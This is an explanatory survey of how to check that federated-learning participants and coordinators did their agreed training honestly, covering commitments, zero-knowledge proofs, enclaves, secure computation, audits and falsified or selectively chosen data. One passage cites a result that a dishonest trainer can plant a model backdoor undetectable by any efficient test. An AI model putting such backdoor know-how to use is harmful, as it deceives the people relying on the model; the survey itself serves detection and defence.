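| Norm checks | Catch only oversized updates | Accept an update of zero |
| Private validation | Catches it if accuracy falls on others' data | May exclude an idle participant, but without naming it |

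An accuracy test can miss a bank that makes a loan model less fair, because the attacks described earlier often changed accuracy very little. FedGT allows other tests, so the coordinator could instead measure the demographic parity gap for each group of banks, provided it had suitable test data. But this test might flag an honest bank whose applicants differ from those of the other banks.

In private validation, an idle hospital's unchanged model scores zero, while honest updates usually score above zero early in training. The servers may therefore leave out the idle hospital's update, but this does not penalize the hospital. It still receives the shared model, and the other hospitals do not find out that it was idle.

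None of the methods reliably catches a cheat that stays within the normal range. In the group of five, a hospital whose patients stay 3.0 days on average could send 0.14 instead of 0.10, which is what the honest hospital with a mean of 3.4 sends. A hospital that trains on a fifth of its records may also send an ordinary-looking update, because a smaller random sample has roughly the same mean as the full set. To catch either one, the other participants would need evidence of how the hospital calculated its update and which records it used.

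## Proving that the agreed training was done

A hospital can prove that it did the agreed training without showing anyone its records. It fixes the records in advance with a cryptographic commitment. With each update, it sends a proof that the agreed training on those records produces exactly that update. Korneev and Ramon call federated learning verifiable if chosen parties can check that all participants did their tasks correctly and without deviation. Detectors do not meet this definition because they test whether an update looks normal, not whether the hospital calculated it as agreed.

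*SoK: Verifiable Integrity Claims for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to check the training process as well as the finished model. It cites a theoretical result that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor no efficient test of the model can find.

### Fixing the records in advance

A commitment is a number that a hospital publishes to fix a value without revealing it. It has to be hiding, so that nobody can work out the value from it, and binding, so that the hospital cannot later claim that it stood for a different value. In one common type, the Pedersen commitment, the hospital commits to a stay of m days by picking a random number r and publishing

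C = g^m × h^r modulo p

where g, h and the prime p are public. With the toy values p = 23, g = 2 and h = 3, a stay of 3 days with r = 5 gives 8 × 243 = 1,944, which is 12 modulo 23. A stay of 4 days with r = 3 gives 18.

The random number hides the length of stay. Without it, anyone could calculate the commitment for every plausible length of stay and see which one matches. The commitment is binding only if the numbers are large enough. In the toy example, the hospital could cheat because a stay of 4 days with r = 9 also gives 12. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can find a second pair that fits.

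Pedersen commitments are also homomorphic, meaning that the product of two commitments is a commitment to the sum of their values. Here, the product of the commitments 12 and 18 is 9 modulo 23. The commitment to the total of 3 + 4 = 7 days, with the random number 5 + 3 = 8, is 2⁷ × 3⁸, which is also 9 modulo 23.

A hospital can combine thousands of records into one short value, a Merkle root, by hashing each record and then hashing the results in pairs until one value is left. With 1,000 records, about ten hashes are enough to show that a record belongs to the set. Korneev and Ramon describe a protocol by Rückel and colleagues in which participants publish this root when they register, and each later proof refers to it. A hospital then cannot swap its records between rounds, though it could have invented them before registering.

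### A proof for one training step

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier of a statement about committed values. It needs three properties. Completeness means an honest hospital can always convince an honest coordinator of a true statement. Soundness means a hospital has only a negligible chance of convincing the coordinator of a false one. Zero knowledge means the coordinator learns nothing except that the statement is true.

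If a hospital has two records, stays of 3 and 4 days, and the shared model is at w = 2.0, the hospital's local mean is 3.5, so its honest update is 0.1 × (3.5 − 2.0) = 0.15.

1. Before training starts, the hospital publishes its commitments, 12 and 18. It keeps the random numbers 5 and 3 to itself.
2. The parties write the training step as a circuit, a list of additions and multiplications of whole numbers. Here one equation is enough: 20 × update = (sum of the stays) − 2w. With an update of 0.15 it reads 3 = 7 − 4, so the hospital has to prove that its committed stays add up to 7.
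3. Anyone can multiply the two commitments to get 9 and divide out 2⁷, which leaves 6. If the stays do add up to 7, then 6 = 3^R modulo 23, where R is the sum of the hospital's random numbers. The hospital has to show that it knows R without revealing it. It picks another random number, 6, and sends 3⁶, which is 16 modulo 23.
4. The coordinator replies with a random challenge, say 4. The hospital answers with 6 + 4 × R = 38, or 5, because powers of 3 repeat after every 11 steps.
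5. The coordinator checks that 3⁵ equals 16 × 6⁴ modulo 23. Both are 13, so it accepts.

The coordinator learns nothing about R from the answer 5, because the hospital added a random number that only the hospital knows. The coordinator learns that the stays add up to 7, but it already knew that from the update. To keep the update secret as well, the hospital can send a commitment to the update and prove that this commitment contains the right value.

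Suppose the hospital does no training and sends zero. The equation becomes 0 = (sum of the stays) − 4, so the hospital has to prove that its stays add up to 4. To do that, it would need a number that makes the same commitment open to 4 instead of 7, and it can't find one when the numbers are of realistic size. Its only other option is to guess the challenge before it sends its first message and work backwards to a message that fits. This succeeds one time in 11 in the toy example and practically never in a real system.

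A hospital whose patients stay 2.0 days on average would also send zero, and it could prove that zero is correct. The proof therefore distinguishes a hospital that trained and got zero from one that sent zero without training, although their updates are identical. It also removes the reason for skipping the work, since a hospital has to train to produce a valid proof, and producing the proof takes far more computation than training.

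With the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, the hospital calculates the challenge by hashing its own first message, so the coordinator does not have to send one. The hospital cannot steer the hash towards a convenient value. This method also lets other hospitals check the proof. They could not trust a live exchange, because a colluding coordinator might have told the hospital the challenge in advance.

### From two records to a neural network

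For a neural network, the circuit has to contain the whole training step: computing the model's predictions, computing the gradients and updating every parameter. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the hospital first rounds its parameters and data to a fixed number of digits. Functions that can't be reduced to additions and multiplications, such as exponentials, need lookups in public tables. The proof must also refer to the model that the coordinator sent in that round. Otherwise, an idle hospital could submit an old update with its old proof.

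Checking a large calculation can be much faster than doing it, because random tests catch errors. Suppose a hospital claims to have multiplied two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices A and B and obtained C. Repeating this the standard way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a column r of 1,000 random numbers and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes three million multiplications. If C is wrong, the two results almost never agree. Several of the fastest proofs of training rely on the sumcheck protocol, which applies similar random tests to numbers that the checker cannot see.

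A training run has thousands of steps, and storing a separate proof for each one takes space. For proof systems with short proofs but long public parameters, Korneev and Ramon calculate how many steps each proof should cover to minimize total storage. If there are n steps, the public parameters for one step have size P, and each proof has size B, then covering k steps per proof takes kP + nB/k of storage, which is smallest at k = √(nB/P). With 10,000 steps, 1 MB of public parameters per step and 1 kB proofs, each proof should cover about three steps, which reduces the total from 11 MB with one proof per step to 6.3 MB.

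Each recursive proof covers the latest training step and also shows that the previous proof was valid, so the last proof covers the whole run and is no longer than the first. In 2024, Korneev and Ramon knew of no work on efficient recursion for federated learning, though they thought it could make proofs practical.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, point out that a trainer can run the agreed algorithm correctly and still bias the model by choosing the random seed that decides which records go into each batch. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 stays with a mean of 3.0 days and a variance of 4, and it takes one step on a random batch of 50. If it tries 1,000 seeds and keeps the one whose batch has the longest average stay, it can expect a batch mean of about 3.9 days. With w = 2.0, it can then send 0.19 instead of about 0.10,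 still with a valid proof. The other participants can prevent this by helping to choose the seed after the hospital has committed to its records.

### Four families of protocols

Korneev and Ramon sort the protocols they found into four families:

- In redundant aggregation, the coordinator adds up extra values alongside the updates. Suppose ten hospitals agree on a secret rule, "seven times the update plus three", and send masked results of this rule together with masked updates of 10 (in hundredths). The totals should be 100 and 730. If the coordinator reports 110 instead of 100, it does not know how to change 730 to match.
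- Protocols with homomorphic hashes or commitments use the property shown above. Each participant publishes a commitment to its update, and the product of all the commitments must match the total that the coordinator announces. A protocol called VeriFL saves work by checking a random combination of many rounds at once.
- Zero-knowledge proofs can cover any calculation, including the coordinator's sum and a hospital's training.
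- In data embedding, participants hide check values in their data before handing them over, and accept the result if the check values come out right. PVD-FL, for example, embeds random vectors to test whether another party multiplied matrices correctly.

Most of this work checks the coordinator. Korneev and Ramon list 17 protocols that verify the sum and only four that verify participants' own training, with PVD-FL in both groups. The imbalance is mainly because redundant sums and homomorphic hashes suit additions but cannot handle the long chains of different operations in machine learning. Among the zero-knowledge protocols in the comparison, three cover the sum and three cover local training.

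Those three prove the training of a linear regression, a naive Bayes classifier (which multiplies simple probabilities for each feature) and a small neural network. All use the Groth16 proof system and leave the aggregation to a blockchain. Groth16 proofs are very short, but each circuit needs its own public parameters, and anyone who kept the secret numbers used to generate them could forge proofs. Modern procedures for generating these parameters are often safe as long as one party is honest. The blockchain replaces the coordinator, but many computers then have to repeat the same sum. Korneev and Ramon see little need for a blockchain among institutions, since at least one institution usually wants the result and can organise the work.

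PVD-FL is the only protocol in their comparison meant to verify both the sum and the training. They do not consider it a full solution because it does not guarantee that all of a participant's actions are correct and remains vulnerable to poisoning.

### When the coordinator helps a cheat

No protocol in the 2024 comparison withstands a coordinator that conspires with a participant to get round the check. In the example of redundant aggregation, if one hospital tells the coordinator the secret rule, the coordinator can announce any total and calculate the matching value. The paper on VerSA, one such protocol, leaves this case out because a theorem rules out protection against it in a related setting. Korneev and Ramon doubt that the theorem settles the matter, because participants in federated learning can exchange messages with each other or prove their work interactively, which the theorem's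 setting does not allow.

Proofs of training do not solve the problem if only the coordinating server checks them. *ByzSFL* (2025) acknowledges that a server colluding with a participant could ignore that participant's invalid proofs. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) offers only privacy when a server and some participants collude, because those participants could submit forged results as their own updates.

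A better approach is to let everyone check the coordinator's calculation. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), participants publish commitments to their updates. The coordinator then proves that it correctly measured how similar each committed update is to the sum of all of them, excluded those below a threshold, and combined the rest. The calculation is guaranteed to be correct even if the coordinator colludes with some of the participants, so it cannot secretly include a partner's update that falls below the threshold.

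Producing and checking the proofs took minutes in their experiments, and the average accuracy loss under attack stayed below 4%. But the coordinator sees every update, so hospitals lose the protection of secure aggregation. The proofs also don't cover local training, so a hospital that skipped it would pass if its invented update resembled the others.

### Checking both sides at once

Korneev and Ramon also found no protocol that fully verifies both participants and coordinator, though this depends partly on what counts as full verification. *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (Lee, Heiss and colleagues, 2024), published a few months before their comparison but not included in it, describes systems that use blockchains and zero-knowledge proofs as already making both local training and aggregation verifiable. Korneev and Ramon do include an earlier system of this kind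 by Heiss and colleagues, but list it only under local training, because its aggregation is only as trustworthy as the blockchain that performs it.

*Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, June 2026) addresses the problem more directly, with a proof that covers each participant's training steps and the central server's update of the shared model. An outsider can check the whole process, from the datasets to the finished model, without seeing the records or the intermediate local models. Because the final check is public, a coordinator could hardly hide that it had accepted an invalid proof. The hospitals do have to agree on a trusted auditor to vouch for the input data.

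The work is a preprint, and its main measurement is on LeNet, a small image network with about 60,000 parameters in its classic form. The gap that Korneev and Ramon described has therefore closed for small models. In a 2026 survey of the field, Rizzini and colleagues consider methods for verifying sums comparatively mature but find that verified training is still resource-intensive and rarely scales to modern models.

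### What proofs of training cost

Proofs of training are much harder to produce than proofs that a finished model gave a certain answer. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, training takes a long time, each step depends on the one before, and much of it is random. Garg and colleagues defined the zero-knowledge proof of training in 2023 and built one for logistic regression. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports that the proof was 350 MB for one pass over 262,144 records with 1,024 features each.

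*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, which can prove the training of an image network with 10 million parameters. Its recursive proof stays at 1.63 MB however many steps the training takes. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) did the same for a recurrent network, a type that processes text one character at a time. The unreviewed preprint *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) keeps a large language model fixed and proves only the training of a small add-on, which makes the circuit about ten times smaller.

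| Work | What one proof covers | Time to produce | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | One step, image network, 10 million parameters, 16 images | 15 minutes | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
| Li and Fan | One step, recurrent network, 12 million parameters | 70 s | 165 kB | 0.02 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One step, small add-on to a language model, 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 s | 220 kB | 0.008 s |
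| Bontekoe and colleagues | One federated round, LeNet | about 150 s | 70 kB | – |

Checking a proof takes little time in every case where a figure is reported. Even if each of ten hospitals checks the other nine in every one of 50 rounds, at 0.13 seconds per proof each hospital spends about a minute checking over the whole run.

The hospital that produces the proof bears the cost. In the earlier estimate, a hospital processes 2.5 million scans over the whole run, which takes about 3.5 hours on one rented graphics processor. In batches of 16, that is 156,250 steps. At Kaizen's 15 minutes per step, the proofs would take almost four and a half years, or about 11,000 times as long as the training. At the same 3 dollars an hour, the training would cost about 10 dollars and the proofs about 117,000 dollars. The scans would probably also be larger than the images Kaizen handled.

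Proving LeNet training looks practical by comparison. Fifty rounds at 150 seconds each take about two hours of proving per hospital, which a project could run overnight. Whether proving stays practical with longer local training depends on how much work each round contains.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how long proving takes. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step, with batches of 64, for an eight-layer network that also has 10 million parameters. It runs on graphics processors and exploits the regular structure of such networks. An image network like Kaizen's does more arithmetic per parameter because it applies the same parameters at many places in each image, and Kaizen's time also includes the work of keeping the proof short over the whole run. At a second per step, the hospital's 156,250 steps would take under two days. Its image model might take longer, but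 the comparison suggests that Kaizen's 15 minutes is not a fixed limit.

Some of the speed may also come from incomplete checks. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier proofs of training and inference had subtle flaws, including gaps that let a cheating model provider deviate from the correct calculation. The paper's own system proves that an XGBoost model was trained correctly. XGBoost combines many small decision trees and works well on tables of the kind banks hold. The system replaces ordinary decimal arithmetic with a fixed number of digits and stays within 1% of the usual accuracy. Two of its five designers work at J.P. Morgan, so at least one bank is researching such proofs.

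### Proving less than the whole run

Participants could reduce the proving time by proving only a sample of steps. The hospital would commit to its model after every step, and the others would then pick a few steps at random for it to prove. Three proofs would take 45 minutes at Kaizen's speed and, like the reruns of three logged steps described earlier, would almost certainly expose a hospital that had invented 80% of its steps. Sampling works much less well against a hospital that wants a biased result, because it can put its whole manipulation into one of the 156,250 steps, and three random proofs would have only a 0.002% chance of finding that step.

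For simple models, a hospital can prove a property of the final model instead of proving each training step. Tan and colleagues consider models whose error function is convex (bowl-shaped), such as linear and logistic regression. The slope is almost zero near the bottom of the bowl, so the hospital only has to prove that the slope at its final model is small. The size of the statement it must prove does not depend on the number of training steps, and the random seed no longer matters.

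A group of hospitals could use the same idea to check a joint estimate. Suppose nine hospitals have a mean stay of 3.0 days and the tenth has 5.0. At the correct result of w = 3.2, the slope (w minus the local mean) is 0.2 at nine hospitals and −1.8 at the tenth, which add up to zero. If the tenth hospital had been idle throughout, w would be 3.0 and the slopes would add up to −2.0. If each hospital proved its slope once, at the end, the total would reveal that the result was wrong, provided the hospitals had committed to their records beforehand. The method doesn't extend to neural networks, because their loss is not shaped like a single bowl.

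*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar shortcut for large language models. The trainer commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses test texts, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them. The trainer then proves how well the committed model does on those texts. The prototype covers only parts of the calculation. For those parts, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking the proof takes less than half a second.

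These numbers look far better than Kaizen's because the proof leaves out the training. The method can show that a model improved on the one the trainer started from. A hospital that returns the shared model unchanged would fail such a test, but a hospital that goes through its data once instead of five times could easily pass.

Other proofs cover a single duty. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs of differentially private training, which show step by step that the trainer limited each record's influence and added the promised noise. They would expose a hospital that leaves out its share of the privacy noise, an omission no one can see in a masked sum. These proofs are also slow, and Liang and colleagues cite a time on the order of 100 hours for the CIFAR-10 photographs.

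### Trusted hardware

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor that shields a program from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. A hospital can run the ordinary training program inside one, without turning it into a circuit. To convince the others that it did so, it uses remote attestation, which Rizzini and colleagues describe in general form:

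1. The parties agree on a training program and calculate its fingerprint, a hash of the code, the settings and the starting state.
2. The coordinator sends the hospital a new random number, so that the hospital cannot reuse an old answer.
3. The hospital's processor takes the fingerprint of the program that is actually in the enclave. It signs this fingerprint, the random number and a public key belonging to the enclave.
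4. The coordinator checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the agreed one. It can then insist that every update carries a signature from that enclave.

A hospital that skips the training cannot get the enclave to sign an update that the program did not calculate. If it changes the settings from five passes to one, the fingerprint no longer matches. *VerifiableFL* (2024) aims to use hardware to back claims about the training algorithm, which data went into the training, and how participants cleaned them. This would cover cleaning, which a hospital can also skip, but the enclave still has to accept whatever records the hospital feeds in.

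The other participants have to trust the processor's manufacturer and the secrecy of the signing key inside it. Rizzini and colleagues note that recent attacks on the design of these processors often weaken their guarantees. The danger is greater here than in a rented data centre, because the suspect owns the machine and can work on it undisturbed for months. If a hospital extracted the signing key, it could attest to training that never happened, and the signatures would look valid. Data leaks from the enclave are a serious problem if the coordinator uses it to combine everyone's updates, but they matter less when the enclave sits in the hospital, which already knows its own records.

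An enclave seems reasonable for hospitals that trust each other fairly well and mainly want to rule out neglect. Banks that could each gain a lot from a biased result might want evidence that does not depend on a rival's hardware.

### Training on secret shares

Secure multi-party computation can be used for the training itself as well as for checking updates. The hospitals train jointly on random-looking shares of their data, so none of them has to prove afterwards that it did its part, and only the finished model is revealed.

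They can add shared numbers without exchanging messages, but they have to communicate to multiply them. A common method uses a prepared set of shared random numbers a, b and c with c = a × b. To multiply x by y, the hospitals reveal only d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random, and calculate

x × y = c + d × b + e × a + d × e

With x = 3, y = 4, a = 5 and b = 7, the revealed values are −2 and −3, and the formula gives 35 − 14 − 15 + 6 = 12. For a million separate multiplications like this, each hospital must send every other hospital two million numbers, or 16 MB at eight bytes each.

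Tags like those in AlphaFL expose any hospital that returns a wrong share, and the others then stop before they reveal the result.

Zheng, Popa and colleagues built a system of this type, Helen, in 2019 for organisations that both cooperate and compete. It trains linear models and protects an honest participant even if all the others are malicious and collude. Each organisation first compresses its records into small summary tables. In a linear regression with 20 features, for example, 420 numbers can summarise the records of any number of patients. This made Helen up to 100,000 times as fast as the same training in a general-purpose system for secure computation. In 2021, some of the same researchers followed it with Cerebro, a platform that supports more kinds of models and adds rules for who receives the result and procedures for auditing a computation later.

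A hospital in such a system only has to trust itself and its own computers. Faster designs such as AlphaFL give the calculation to two servers instead, and the hospitals must trust that at least one is honest. In Helen's setting, if one hospital skips its part of the joint calculation, no hospital gets a model. This strongly deters free-riding, but it also lets one malicious or broken participant block the whole project.

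The method does not prevent a hospital from entering false records, and it requires a great deal of communication for large neural networks. It is better suited to a small group running a regression on sensitive data, such as the joint estimate of the average stay, than to a group training an image model for weeks.

### Training logs

Proof of learning, in which a checker reruns a few steps from the training log, requires the least extra computation of these methods because the training itself hardly changes. Jia and colleagues proposed it in 2021. Later work, including Fang and colleagues' *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that a dishonest participant can construct logs that pass the check without doing the recorded training. *OVIG* (2026) proposes a similar check that examines the gradients for evidence of honest training.

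A full rerun is harder to cheat on than a check of a few samples, and it takes surprisingly little time and storage. In one test in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, the training took 11 seconds, the audit took 13.5 seconds and the log took up 18 MB. The paper reports that its method is about 220 times as efficient per step as Kaizen's proofs on the network that Kaizen used. If the trainer and the auditor disagree, they can find the first differing step by repeatedly halving the log. This takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 logged steps, and a third party then has to rerun only that one step to settle who is right.

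As in the on-site audits described earlier, the auditor must see the records, and the other hospitals must trust the auditor to keep the records secret and report honestly. Commitments to the records and the log would stop the audited hospital from changing either before a visit. For a large image model, an audit is currently far more realistic than a proof, because the audit takes about as long as the training, while the proof takes thousands of times as long.

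## Correct computation on false data

A hospital can prove every step of its training and still train on false records. In the running example, all ten hospitals have a mean stay of 3.0 days. Before registering, the tenth adds two days to every stay in its files, which raises its mean to 5.0. It then commits to these records and trains as agreed. Every update it sends has a valid proof, yet the joint estimate settles at 3.2 days, as in the earlier example without proofs.

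The toy proof from the previous section, in which a hospital proved that stays of 3 and 4 days add up to 7, also works on false stays. If the hospital changes the stays to 5 and 6 before committing, it sends 0.35 instead of 0.15 and must prove that they add up to 11. With the same random numbers as before, its commitments are 2 and 3. The coordinator multiplies them to get 6 and divides by 2¹¹, which is 1 modulo 23. The result is still 6, as in the honest case, so the rest of the proof is identical.

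A proof of training shows that the hospital ran the agreed computation on the data it committed to, but not that those data are true. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network*, Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe such a proof as showing that someone honestly computed the output from a given algorithm, public inputs and "some specific private inputs". It does not cover where the private inputs came from.

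Some papers conflate the two claims. Wang and colleagues suggest that commitments and proofs can ensure the "authenticity and integrity" of the data. These tools can ensure integrity, because nobody can change committed data unnoticed, but not authenticity, because a hospital can commit to forged data. George, Mishra and Abidin (2026), who present a framework for proving that participants follow agreed rules in *PoCoFL*, state explicitly that a proof does not show that the data is genuine or representative. Korneev and Ramon's survey excludes protocols that check only the origin of data, so a system can meet its definition of verifiable federated learning even if a hospital trains on invented patients.

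### What a commitment at registration achieves

In *Fairness, Integrity, and Privacy in a Scalable Blockchain-based Federated Learning System* (Rückel, Sedlmeir and Hofmann, 2021), each participant registers the Merkle root of its dataset, a single hash that changes if any record does. Each later proof recomputes the root from the training records and compares it with the registered one.

A registered root prevents a hospital from swapping records between rounds. Without one, the tenth hospital could train honestly for 49 rounds and use false records only in the last. One round moves the estimate by a hundredth of the difference between the false mean and the true one, so a false mean of 23 days would add 0.2 days. With a registered root, the hospital would have to use the false records in all 50 rounds, and the estimate would climb to almost 5.0 days, which the other hospitals could hardly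 overlook.

The hospital also can't tailor its records to what the others send. Suppose it wants the estimate to end at 3.2 days. If the other nine have a mean of 3.0, it needs a false mean of 5.0, but if they have a mean of 2.9, it needs 5.9. During training, it could work out the others' mean from the shared model and adjust its data, but if it has to register its data first, it has to guess. In the scheme by Rückel and colleagues, committing to the data first also stops participants from picking data that would give them favourable privacy noise.

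None of this helps against records that were already false at registration. A registered root also goes out of date, because hospitals admit new patients and correct old files. If the tenth hospital could register a new dataset every year, it could add two days to every stay each time. The group could instead require it to keep the old records and only add new ones. With 1,000 honest records registered and 100 new ones, the hospital would have to report an average stay of 25 days for the new patients to raise its mean to 5.0.

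Deletions need a rule as well. Patients may withdraw their consent, and a hospital could invent withdrawals to remove short stays from its data. The group could ask each hospital how many records it deleted and let an auditor check the reasons.

### Records signed at their source

If someone other than the hospital signs the records when they are created, the hospital can't alter them later without invalidating the signatures. Lee and colleagues designed a system for certified medical devices, such as blood pressure monitors. Each device signs its readings in batches. The hospital then proves that a registered device signed the batch and that the hospital trained on those readings, without revealing the readings or the device's key.

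Checking the signature adds little to the proving time. In a test with wearable-sensor data and a small neural network, proving a batch of 40 readings took 155 seconds, compared with 147 seconds for an earlier system that proves only the training. At that speed, a hospital with 1,000 readings would need about 65 minutes of proving for one pass over its data. The test used a single participant and software-simulated devices, so it is only weak evidence of how hard it would be to equip real hospitals.

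The readings stay private, but each participant submits its updated model to a blockchain, where the others can see it. The hospitals would therefore need another way to protect their updates.

A signature also covers only what the device recorded. If a nurse wears a patient's blood pressure cuff, the device signs a genuine reading from the wrong person. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the authority that certifies the devices could issue certificates for faulty or non-existent ones. They propose that devices sign a running count with each batch, to stop participants from reusing old updates. The count could also expose batches that hospitals left out, if they had to account for every number.

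Many useful records come from people, since no device measures, for example, whether a patient was ready to go home. *TEE-based Selective Testing of Local Workers in Federated Learning Systems* (2021) assumes that authorised staff sign medical records, with one signature covering both the inputs and the outcome. A manager who wanted to falsify the records of 1,000 hospital stays would need the signatures of the staff responsible or access to their keys. This makes fraud harder to organise, but the signers still work for the hospital under suspicion.

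For banks, a payment network could act as the outside signer for the transactions it carries, but it usually doesn't know which of them were fraudulent. A bank that wanted to bias a shared fraud detector could leave the signed transactions unchanged and change the fraud labels.

Once a hospital cleans its data, for example by converting units or removing duplicates, the signature on the original batch no longer matches, so the hospital must also prove that it cleaned the data as agreed. *ExclaveFL* (2024) uses trusted hardware for this. It argues that the hardware must attest to each data transformation during training, because a check when a participant first connects would not cover what happens afterwards.

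### Proofs that data have agreed properties

A hospital can also prove what share of its records has a certain attribute, such as the proportion that belongs to women. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) describes how a trainer can show that this share matches the value a customer or regulator expects. The verifier learns the share but need not see the records. The paper assumes that the verifier has its own dataset from the same distribution. Such a dataset would be hard to find for a hospital with unusual patients.

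These proofs rule out only data that break the agreed condition. Suppose the ten hospitals require every mean stay to lie between 2 and 4 days. The cheating hospital can no longer claim 5.0, but it can claim 4.0 and move the estimate to 3.1. An honest hospital whose patients stay 5.0 days on average has to leave the federation.

Rückel and colleagues have participants prove that each column of their data has a mean near 0 and a variance near 1. This catches a badly scaled dataset, but a dishonest participant can pass the check by changing which values are paired. Suppose a hospital has four patients whose standardized severity scores are −1, −1, 1 and 1, and whose standardized lengths of stay are the same. Sicker patients stay longer, and the regression line has a slope of 1. If the hospital reverses the order of the stays, both columns keep a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but the slope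 becomes −1. With nine honest hospitals of equal weight, the joint slope falls from 1 to 0.8.

George and colleagues let a group set its own conditions, for example that each hospital's model must reach a certain quality on that hospital's own data. A verifier learns only that the condition holds, along with whatever the hospital has agreed to make public. But a cheat can invent data that are easy to predict. Suppose individual stays have a variance of 4 and training has settled at 3.2 days:

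- An honest hospital with a mean of 3.0 has a local model of 3.18 and an average squared error of 4.03.
- A cheat that gives every invented patient a stay of exactly 5 days has a local model of 3.38 and an error of 2.62.
- An honest hospital with a true mean of 5.0 has the same local model as the cheat but an error of 6.62.

A limit of 4.5 would admit the cheat and exclude the honest hospital with sicker patients. George and colleagues accept that their framework admits any contribution that meets the chosen condition, even one that does not improve the model. A group's protection therefore depends on the conditions it chooses.

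### Sampling the original records

An auditor can compare a random sample of the training records with the hospital's original files. The hospital must register its Merkle root before the auditor draws the sample, so that it can't correct false records once it knows which ones the auditor wants. For each sampled record, the hospital shows the auditor the original file and the hashes that link the record to the root.

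If the hospital added two days to all 1,000 stays in the training data but left the original files alone, comparing a single record with its original file would expose the change. The hospital could instead falsify fewer records by larger amounts, but to raise its mean by two days, it would still have to add 2,000 days in total. If every hospital must also prove that no stay exceeds 30 days, the dishonest hospital has to falsify at least 67 records, and a random sample of 30 records has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

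Smaller shifts are harder to find. As few as seven false records can raise the hospital's mean by 0.2 days, and a sample of 30 would miss all of them about 81% of the time, though the joint estimate would move by only 0.02 days. Honest errors also complicate the audit. If 2% of records contain a typing mistake, a sample of 30 has a 45% chance of including at least one. The auditor would have to check whether the errors mostly point in the same direction before accusing anyone.

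The audit reduces the privacy of 30 patients, though the other hospitals need not see their files. *TEE-based Selective Testing* proposes using trusted hardware to test selected participants for false data, training data they did not choose at random, and skipped computation. It assumes that records are signed and does not consider a coordinator that tries to learn the data. Neither kind of audit would catch a hospital that falsified the original file, or got a false record signed, when the patient was discharged.

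### Comparison with outside statistics

Insurers and health authorities often have figures that a group could use to check a hospital's data. If an insurer's bills show a mean stay of 3.0 days at the tenth hospital, the hospital would have to explain why its training data have a mean of 5.0. A hospital could prove that its committed mean is close to the insurer's figure without revealing individual stays. The proof reveals very little more about patients if the figure is already public, but the check only works if the hospital did not supply the figure and both sources cover the same patients.

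A dishonest participant can keep its totals correct while falsifying the comparison under study. Suppose ten hospitals want to know whether a device shortens stays, and the tenth earns royalties on it. Half of the tenth hospital's patients have the device, and patients with and without it both stay 3.0 days on average. The hospital instead reports 2.0 days for patients with the device and 4.0 for the rest. Its overall mean is still 3.0 days, which matches the insurer's figure, but the device now appears to shorten stays by two days. If the device has no effect at the other nine hospitals, the joint estimate is a reduction of 0.2 days. The insurer could detect this only if it knew which patients had the device.

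### Genuine patients, selectively included

A hospital can also bias the result without falsifying any records, by leaving some patients out. Suppose 500 of its patients stay one day and 500 stay five days, for a mean of 3.0 days. If it registers only the five-day stays, its mean is 5.0. With equal weights, the joint estimate moves to 3.2, the same as with falsified data. With weights based on record counts, the estimate moves to 3.11, because the hospital loses influence by registering fewer patients.

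Every registered record is real, so checking signatures and auditing the training data would reveal nothing wrong. The auditor has to start from a list of all the hospital's patients and ask why some are missing from the registered data. An outside count of 1,000 discharges would also show that records are missing.

The hospital may have good reasons for leaving patients out. Some may have refused consent, or their files may be incomplete, and these patients may differ from the rest. Whether leaving them out is cheating therefore depends on what the hospitals agreed. If they wrote down a rule, such as "all patients discharged in 2025 who did not object", the auditor can check the data against it. Without a written rule, the hospital could decide which patients count after seeing how long they stayed.

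### Honest mistakes in labels

Suppose a hospital's radiologists label scans in good faith but miss one tumour in ten. Some of their labels are false, but the hospital believes them. Neither signatures nor an audit would reveal the errors, because the radiologists would sign the labels and the auditor would find the same ones in the patients' files. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a tumour, the hospital reports 90, which is within the normal variation for a sample of that size.

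Only a second reading of the scans could reveal the problem. An outside radiologist who reread 50 randomly chosen scans and made no mistakes would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one missed tumour. The radiologist would have to see the scans, and a single disagreement would not show whether the hospital was careless or dishonest.

George and colleagues treat compromised, faulty, negligent and malicious participants alike, because any of them may break an agreed rule. That makes sense for deciding whether to accept an update, but it is not a fair basis for penalties. They also point out that regulation treats the quality of training data as a matter of data governance. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets requirements for the origin and quality of training data in high-risk systems, and these apply to regulated products such as medical devices from August 2028. So hospitals may have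 to document how they label scans anyway, and a group could reuse those documents in its audits.

### Synthetic patients to fill a quota

A hospital that promised 1,000 records but has only 800 might generate the other 200 with software. If the synthetic patients closely resemble the real ones, the hospital's mean stays at 3.0 and the joint estimate doesn't change. The hospital has overstated its contribution and gets more weight than its real data justify, but it has not biased the result or skipped any computation, because it trains on all 1,000 records. The standard error of its mean is 0.071 days, compared with 0.063 for 1,000 real patients, because the synthetic records add no new information to the 800 real ones.

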